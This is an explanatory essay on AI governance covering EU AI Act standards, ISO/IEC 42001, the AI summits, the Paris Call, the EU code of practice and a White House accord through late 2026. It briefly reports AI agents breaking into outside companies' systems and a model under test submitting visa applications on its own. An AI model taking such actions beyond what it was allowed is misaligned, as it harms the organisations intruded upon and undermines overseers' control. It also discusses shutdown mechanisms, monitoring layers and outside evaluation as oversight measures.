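The standard's two points came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which has never shown how it chose them. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had written the standard and pushed it through. Nobody outside the agency has proved that it holds d. The design was still dangerous. In 2015 the company Juniper discovered that intruders had put their own point in its firewalls, which would have let them read encrypted traffic.

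NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, eight years after publishing it. Outside reviewers told NIST that it needed more cryptographers of its own so it would not depend on the NSA's. Two cryptographers at the company Certicom had described the trapdoor in a 2005 patent application, so a serious technical objection was available to the committees. By Resnick's test, a standard that left that objection unanswered would not have had consensus, however many delegates supported it.

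The NSA's next proposals had a harder time. In 2013 it published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices, and American delegates later proposed them to ISO. Experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other countries objected that the agency had not properly explained its design choices, and some mentioned Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but in 2018 ISO's cryptography committee dropped the rest as well. (A different ISO/IEC committee adopted both ciphers for radio tags the same year.)

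Nobody has published a practical attack on the full versions of Simon or Speck, so ISO may have refused two good ciphers. The refusal was still sensible, because device makers had alternatives and a hidden trapdoor can do damage for years before anyone finds it. Similar caution would make sense if one developer mostly designed a test of dangerous AI capabilities. The committee could insist that the developer explain how it chose the questions and the passing score, as the cryptographers did with the NSA.

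### Europe's late AI standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that companies could follow to comply with the AI Act. The standards were due by 30 April 2025 and were to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee the two bodies had set up in 2021. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply from August 2026.

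The timetable mattered because standards have legal effect under EU product law. If a company follows a standard that the Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can prove compliance in other ways, but it then has to work out for itself what a phrase like "an appropriate level of accuracy" means. The European Union (2012), in its regulation on standards, recognised that legal requirements should be "precisely defined" so that standards bodies don't misinterpret them. Many of the AI Act's requirements are not defined that precisely.

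JTC 21 missed the deadline on all the main subjects, though it had some good reasons. The Act's final text appeared only in July 2024, and many existing ISO standards dealt with risks to an organisation, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee also had to find consensus among experts from more than twenty countries on subjects with little settled practice.

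In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. Under these measures, a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and JTC 21 could publish a standard directly after a successful public enquiry, the 12-week stage at which members vote and anyone can comment. Ordinarily, a committee may skip the final vote only if it has accepted no technical changes since the enquiry. The shortcut saves at least the eight weeks of voting, but members may lose the chance to vote on the final wording. That is a drawback for a standard with legal effects, although members who dislike a draft can still vote against it at the enquiry.

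EN 18286, a standard on quality management, was ready by the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had listed the standard in the Official Journal (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The listing came nearly 18 months after the original deadline, and the standard covers only one of the ten subjects. By early December there was no sign that standards on the other nine had got as far.

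Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Missing standards were the main official reason for the delay, but many companies had also lobbied for it, and some governments had not yet appointed their regulators. The duties stayed the same, and the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned.

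The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards and other support were ready, with 2027 and 2028 as the latest dates. That would have been risky because companies that would rather not follow the rules could have postponed them by raising objections to the standards. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, someone eventually concedes because both sides lose money while they argue, but these companies lose nothing from delay. The fixed dates in the final version are better because companies that stall will face the legal duties anyway, without a standard to help them.

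### Should engineers decide questions of rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, examined JTC 21's membership in January 2025. Of the 143 members it counted, about 55 percent came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. Those figures don't show how anyone voted, and a consultant isn't necessarily working for a technology company. But companies can afford years of meetings more easily than charities can, which is one common way that capture happens.

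Outsiders also find it hard to check the committee's work. CEN-CENELEC's rules discourage members from sharing working documents with anyone outside the bodies involved. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

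The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, that standards bodies would do much of its real rule-making. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified women and 10 percent of qualified men. Someone has to decide whether that gap is acceptable, and whether to compare these error rates or to check that the same score predicts the same job performance for both groups. A tool generally can't satisfy both measures when the groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified, and choosing between them is a decision about fairness that can't be settled mathematically. A standard could let the developer choose and require only that it document its reasons, but that would move the decision from a committee to a company.

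Defenders of the system reply that regulators don't know enough to write the details themselves. The EU came to rely on standards in the 1980s because its lawmakers had spent years negotiating technical rules for individual products, and the rules were often out of date by the time they became law. AI changes faster than most of those products, and the people who know how to test it work mostly in companies and universities.

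The Commission also keeps some control. It can refuse to list a standard, and it can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Consultants check drafts against the law before the final vote. Under the policy in CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a member that supported a draft earlier may vote against it for only a few reasons, and a bad assessment is one of them. But checking a standard requires some of the same knowledge as writing one, so a regulator that lacks experts will be weak at both.

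The defenders are right about the technical details, but their argument doesn't apply to the choice of how large a gap in error rates the public should accept. Engineers know best how to measure the gap, how much data a reliable measurement needs and what reducing the gap would cost. Lawmakers could set the limit, or at least the measure, and leave the technical questions to the committee. This would take longer in parliament, but it would give JTC 21 the precise requirements that the EU's own regulation on standards recommends.

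### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies that don't want to wait for Europe can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023. A company has to adopt a policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, give staff clear responsibilities, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor then checks that it does these things. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and several large cloud providers have one too.

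The certificate covers how a company is managed, not its models. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no dangerous-capability test that a model must pass, so a company could follow its procedures and still release a model that another certified company would have held back. The procedures may still help, since a developer that records its risks and names someone responsible for them is more likely to notice a problem. Such a general standard is also easy to agree on, because a hospital and a frontier developer can both comply without changing what they build.

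No published study appears to link ISO/IEC 42001 to safer AI systems. The closest evidence comes from ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management. In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared about 3,000 American industrial facilities and found that certified ones had reduced their pollution more than the others. But in 2011, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that certified facilities did no better than uncertified ones if they implemented the standard poorly, which suggests that auditors don't always catch poor implementation.

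Pollution is also easier to measure than harm from AI. A useful study of ISO/IEC 42001 would compare incidents at certified companies, before and after certification, with those at similar companies that never sought a certificate. Careful companies are probably more likely to apply, and certified ones may report more incidents simply because the standard requires them to keep records, so the study would need to account for both effects.

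## What have the AI summits agreed, and was it sound?

An AI summit lasts a few days, whereas a standards committee may spend years on one document. The summit's host usually wants a declaration to show for it. Diplomats draft the text beforehand, and each government then decides whether to sign. No country has a veto, because the others can sign without it. But if the host badly wants a particular government to sign, it has to offer wording that government will accept, so a reluctant government can still weaken the text for everyone.

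The table lists the main meetings and declarations since 2023. None of them is legally binding.

| Meeting or text | Who signed | Who stayed out | What the signatories took on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI power | To study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | China | To work on shared risk thresholds |
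| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | US, UK | Broad principles |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary cooperation |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Nobody; 170 countries took part | – | Nothing |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | US, China, UK, Japan, India, France | Nothing; they call for action |
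| US-China channel, September 2026 | US, China | – | To set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 leaders and 11 "AI leaders", by Macron's count | US, China, Google, Meta | Shutdown mechanisms, published findings, whistleblower channels |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | The summit issued a call to action | – | Nothing; the text urges investment |

### The first four summits

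Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries that signed its declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China signed, which was an achievement. But the signatories promised little beyond studying the risks and making their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate". A smaller group without China went further and agreed with the main Western developers that governments should help test new models before and after release.

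In Seoul six months later, ministers described the dangers more precisely, such as models that help terrorists make biological weapons or that evade human oversight. They also undertook to work out shared thresholds, meaning the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without extra safeguards. Proposals were due before the next summit. (Sixteen companies signed their own safety commitments at the same meeting.)

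That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and its declaration contained no thresholds. It dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs and energy use, and mentioned safety as one aim among many. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech, while a British spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Some critics suspected that Britain mostly wanted to stay close to Washington.

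India's summit in February 2026 brought the two of them back. Its declaration covered access to computing power, skills, science and energy efficiency, through voluntary initiatives. Judged by Bletchley's aims, the text is very weak. A government that mainly worries about being left out of AI could reasonably prefer it, because it at least addresses that problem. But even for that government the text has a serious gap, since it required no signatory to share or pay for computing power.

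### 170 countries in one room

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. It drew 170 countries, according to *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which Finlay wrote with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of those countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI (*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, allAfrica, 2026).

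The Dialogue had wider participation than any other AI meeting, but it was never meant to produce a negotiated agreement, so its attendance shows only that the UN is good at convening governments. Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, described deep disagreement about what governance is for beneath a polite consensus. The United States and China attended but were reluctant to make collective commitments. He thought participants gave much less attention to military uses, mass surveillance and the power of large companies in order to avoid open disagreement. He still considered the meeting a milestone because it would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

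Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to do something more definite in the Dialogue's next round, in May 2027. They propose a formal way to bring the UN scientific panel's evidence into the talks, a fund to help poorer countries attend, and a common safety baseline built from existing texts such as the Seoul commitments. The baseline is the most useful of these ideas, although it will also contain the compromises governments made in those earlier texts.

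### The September call

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), which contains the strongest demands so far. They and their co-signatories call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They call on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

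The launch list has leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, plus the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. Reports differ on whether France signed. It isn't on the launch list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on 23 September that it had not yet signed. France may have joined later, since the statement stayed open to other leaders. The United States, China, Britain, Japan, India and South Korea were also missing.

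The strong language committed the signatories to very little. They addressed the demand for mandatory testing to companies, but only a government can make a test mandatory. The text sets no date for passing such a law, and few signatories have a frontier developer to regulate. Germany, Canada and the others could still do a good deal without an international institution by requiring the tests of any company that wants to sell to their citizens.

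### Two parties, and the right two

A few days later, the United States and China reached a much narrower agreement at a three-day summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American announcement refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese announcement refers to "AI".

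Such a channel could be valuable. In that summer's OpenAI incident, the agents broke into an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the American government. A quick call could have explained what had happened and helped stop the intrusion. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a good precedent. It reduced the risk of a misunderstanding, though it removed no weapons. In June 1967, during war in the Middle East, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to help a damaged ship and were not joining the fighting.

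A promise to use the channel should also be the easiest kind to keep, because both countries gain from avoiding an accidental crisis. But a government that had deliberately launched an attack would call it an accident too, and the channel gives the other side no way to check. Each government may also prefer to keep quiet about an incident that reveals how capable its models are or how poorly it controls them. In the sentences they published about the channel, the two governments do not define an incident or say how soon one must be reported.

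Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though some experts thought its working groups could keep problems from escalating. On 29 September, the day he signed a voluntary accord with American AI companies, Trump said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the dialogue seems to have gone ahead. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two countries had launched it (Sputnik (2026), in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

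The channel has better participation than any of the large declarations since New Delhi, because it includes both countries where most frontier developers work. But it requires the least of any agreement that requires action at all. Neither government has to test a model, publish a result or delay a release.

### What the Paris Call requires

French President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting of governments and companies on 9 November 2026. About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is unusual because both governments and developers signed it.

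Published lists of signatories differ because the declaration stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI without explanation.

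The latest count comes from Macron, who said in a video message to the Bridgetown summit on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. That suggests up to nine more governments and perhaps one more company than the earlier lists, but allAfrica's report of his message does not name them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that Bessent took part but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. Amazon, xAI and every Chinese developer are also missing from the lists from 9 and 10 November. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose conduct matters most, did sign.

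Some of the promises in the text are much firmer than others.

| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers | To build mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations "within their control", with no agreed trigger |
| Findings | All signatories | To publish evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings, and nobody has to justify what they withhold |
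| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure, confidential channels without fear of retaliation | Covers concerns about "systemic risks" |
| Disclosure | Developers | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No date or level of detail |
| Outside evaluation | Developers | To support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Several qualifiers, discussed below |
| Incidents | All signatories | To "recognize the value" of better reporting | They are still exploring whether a new mechanism would help |

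The first three are real promises in that an outsider could notice if a signatory did nothing, for example if a government offered whistleblowers no channel. The shutdown promise is useful because it covers models that a company runs internally before the public knows they exist. It is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. A developer could also build an excellent shutdown mechanism and never use it, since the text doesn't say what should trigger a shutdown.

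The promise on outside evaluation is the one that the drafters hedged most heavily. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Suppose one developer gives outside testers two weeks with each new model and another gives them no access. Both could say that they are keeping to their existing practices. On this subject, then, the text has almost no depth. (An earlier passage refers to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without any of these qualifiers, but it applies to standards that national authorities have set or recognised, and on many risks they have set none.)

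In September, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway called for mandatory testing before release. Seven weeks later they signed the Paris Call, which required outside testing only where appropriate. The main difference was that the companies that would undergo the tests were now signing too. This looks like an example of Underdal's law, in which the least willing party sets the limit. The weaker terms don't make the Paris Call the worse agreement, however, because developers were making promises about their own conduct. A weak promise from OpenAI may change more than the strong demands that governments such as Iceland's made of others in September.

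The wording on verification may also not have been settled until late. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, and the copy in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. The Canadian page may simply have used an earlier draft.

The French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as weak, which is fair, because the text has no deadlines, no shared limit on acceptable risk and no penalty for a company that ignores it. Stanciuc reports that Macron defended it by arguing that the risks are real, that everyone has to act together and that the meeting produced commitments on independent evaluation, shared alerts and developers' responsibility. Because the text is voluntary, it also took effect the day companies signed it, which no treaty could have done.

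He made a better argument at Bridgetown, where he said that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles to get access to markets. This would give Google and Meta a reason to sign, and it would use the main leverage that countries without frontier developers have. But under the present wording, a company could meet the condition by promising to go on as before. Governments would need to remove the qualifiers first, and some current signatories might then leave.

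### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit's recommendations are not binding. Its Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computing chips and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

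Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. She also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Unlike the UN proposals, these rules don't need American or Chinese consent to become law. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse its terms and lose very little. Caribbean or African countries that insisted on the same terms together would be harder to refuse. Even then, a kill switch would only stop local use, not an attack by an agent running abroad.

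At the close of the summit, Guterres called on UN members to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that need it. He urged governments to develop the framework within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments.

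A year is enough time to agree on incident reporting for AI. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, and it came into force a month later. AI incident reporting is a similar problem, because every country benefits from a warning and the duty to give one is fairly light. Independent oversight is much harder to agree on. It would require American and Chinese companies to open their models to outsiders, and the United States has already said that it won't cede authority over AI to international bodies. If the UN insists on putting both in one text, the argument over oversight could delay the reporting rules as well.

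These talks could also take place outside the UN. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 is much smaller than the UN and includes both the United States and China, though it also works by consensus.

### Have the texts become deeper?

The wording has become more specific. In 2023 governments recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and by late 2026 some were naming loss of control, shutdown mechanisms and whistleblowers. But a text can describe a danger in detail without requiring anyone to act on it, so following single subjects through the declarations reveals more than looking at how specific the wording is.

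The least progress has been on thresholds. Ministers promised in Seoul to develop proposals, but the next summit agreed none and the Paris Call has none. The September signatories imagined an institution that would convene when models crossed thresholds, but nobody has set them. On testing, the Bletchley side agreement gave governments a role before release. The Paris Call is vaguer about who tests and when, although it includes more developers from outside the biggest companies. Governments have moved furthest on incident reporting, from nothing at Bletchley to a promised US-China channel and a promise in Paris to look into more. The promises on shutdown and whistleblowers are also new in a summit declaration. Overall, the agreements have deepened slightly since 2023, almost entirely in the last few months of 2026.

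The number of signatories rose from about 30 at Bletchley and Seoul to about 60 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi, while the safety content shrank. Safety returned in September and November 2026, in texts with far fewer signatories. This pattern fits the trade-off between depth and participation, but it does not prove that the summits lost their focus on safety because they let more countries in.

But other explanations fit equally well. France and India chose their own themes for their summits, and a new American government hostile to AI regulation took office three weeks before the Paris meeting. The incidents of mid-2026 then made safety urgent again, which would probably have changed the texts regardless of who signed them. Seoul doesn't fit the pattern, since the ministers' statement had more than twice as many signatories as the leaders' declaration and was more specific about thresholds.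 The five governments that signed both the September call and the Paris Call provide better evidence, because little else changed in the seven weeks between them. Even there, the likely cause of the dilution was who joined, not how many, since it came with about ten companies rather than dozens of extra countries.

### What the summits set in motion

The most useful results of the early summits came from work that followed them. Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing AI at the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. After a statement of intent at Seoul, nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, the network found that small differences in how institutes set up the same test could change a model's score. Experts need to solve problems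 like this before any common testing rule can work.

The British and American institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. The summits deserve only part of the credit, because Britain had already created a forerunner of its institute and domestic policy was likely to produce an American one. But a summit gave both governments a deadline for announcing something, and the network would probably not exist without the Seoul summit.

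In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories of the Paris Call recognised that the network could help make test results comparable across countries. It has survived changes of government and the summits' shift towards other subjects, perhaps because joint testing doesn't require anyone to accept limits. The network can't stop a release or make a developer hand over a model.

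China is not a member. The institutes can still test many Chinese models, because the developers publish the weights. But the institutes get the weights at the same time as everyone else, so a bad test result comes too late to stop the release.

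## Do codes of practice and company pledges change what companies do?

Testing institutes can find a fault in a model, but the company that built it usually decides what to do about it. Governments have therefore asked developers for promises about their conduct. The main ones are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, the code of conduct that the G7 adopted under its Hiroshima Process, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (the only one backed by a law), and an accord that six companies signed with Donald Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026.

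### Writing a policy by a deadline

At Seoul, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In its framework, a company explains which severe dangers it tests for, how dangerous a model would have to be before it needed stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards are. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the threshold, though each company chooses its own threshold.

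Four more companies joined the original sixteen. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so at most nine were a response to it. Several of the nine, including Amazon's and Meta's, came out just days before the Paris meeting, which is good evidence that the deadline mattered.

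The effectiveness score roughly estimates how much difference the pledge made. If only three companies would have published without the pledge, and the best attainable result was for all twenty to publish, the score is (12 − 3) ÷ (20 − 3), or about 0.53. If four of the nine newcomers would have published anyway, it falls to 5/13, or about 0.38. Either figure is respectable for a pledge without penalties, though the score counts documents and doesn't measure their quality.

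The Hiroshima code, which the G7 published in October 2023, requires less. It lists eleven actions, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, reporting their limitations and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Since February 2025 companies have been able to describe what they do about each subject in a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Japanese telecoms firms. Readers can compare companies because everyone answers the same questions, but the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, and a company can take part fully by describing what it already does.

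### How Europe wrote its code

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it gives little detail on how. Technical standards would take years, so the Act provided for a code of practice to provide that detail in the meantime.

Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part in the drafting, which began in September 2024. They commented but did not vote. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, decided what to change and wrote each draft. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. No company could veto a clause, which is unusual for a text that companies would later sign. But any company could threaten not to sign, and the code would have been little use if the main developers had stayed out.

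The developers also had better access. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that model developers had been invited to their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups often had to compete for attention by voting up questions on an online platform. Some extra contact was reasonable, because only developers could explain what a rule would mean inside their companies, but it also gave them more chances to argue for weaker rules.

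The first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final code, in July 2025, lists four that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. It no longer lists discrimination and automated AI research separately. Developers still have to consider whether their models pose other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that the models don't. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested when the change appeared in the third draft.

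There was a case for the change, since whether a model discriminates depends heavily on what a customer uses it for, and other parts of the AI Act deal with uses such as hiring. But a short list can miss harms. In January 2026 the Commission used the EU's law on online platforms to open an investigation into sexualised images of real people that users had made with xAI's Grok. None of the code's four named risks clearly covers that harm.

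The drafters also cut the safety commitments from sixteen in the third draft to ten, partly by merging them. The remaining commitments are still much more specific than anything in the other three instruments. A developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. Signatories of the Paris Call support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". The code also requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the Commission within five days and a disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

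### Who signed, and what they got for it

About two dozen companies had signed the EU code when the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer signed.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House accord |
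|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |

Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act until a European standard is available. This is weaker than the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a standard, but it removes much of the same uncertainty about how to comply. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets fines. Meta, which did not sign, has to obey the same law without this help and can expect more requests for information.

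The Commission gave signatories a year to adjust. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine on a model developer under these powers appears to be public yet. Four months is a short time for such a case, so the lack of public fines is only weak evidence about whether the Commission will use its powers.

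The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a good early test of the code, but outsiders can't tell whether the code worked, failed or didn't apply. If the five-day rule applied, OpenAI should have reported the break-in to the Commission quickly. These reports are confidential, though, and it is debatable how far the rule covers a model that a company is still evaluating.

### One page from the White House

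Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had rejected Europe's code, was the main drafter of the American accord. According to Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the White House lunch the following week, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win support for it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

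Those who did were Trump, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They agreed to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure they don't break into technical systems.
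- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The accord's wording about auditors has the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Suppose a company decides to review one in every thousand sessions in which its agents use outside computers. An auditor could confirm that it does so and that the control is operating as intended, but the accord leaves the company to decide whether one in a thousand is enough.

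The board committee will also matter more at some companies than at others. OpenAI has had an independent safety committee on its board since 2024. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so a committee that wanted to stop a release would be opposing the person who can replace its members. A control team also does little good if managers ignore it. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

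The voluntary accord on AI standards has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police one another, because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies do have a reason to worry about their rivals' accidents, which could lead to regulation of them all. But they know little about what happens inside one another's companies, and each would prefer that someone else slow down.

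The signatories wrote only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, which does not oblige anyone to propose or support a bill.

### What happened by December

The accord had more follow-up than its vague text suggested. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). A State Department spokesman said the force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the force was telling developers to report such incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

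On 3 December the task force met the six companies and set the dates that the accord lacked. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

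The auditors arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. That might be useful if the companies let them comment on the standards. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the arrangement is still voluntary.

The dates make the promises easier to check. They may also make them slightly easier to enforce, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely announced it had an independent auditor would run a legal risk that a company with disappointing "robust internal controls" would not. The Commission would have to choose to bring the case, and its chairman helps run the task force that negotiated the promises.

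### Did one senator stop a safety bill the same day?

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and under that procedure one objection is enough to block a bill. The Senate did not vote, and the bill did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

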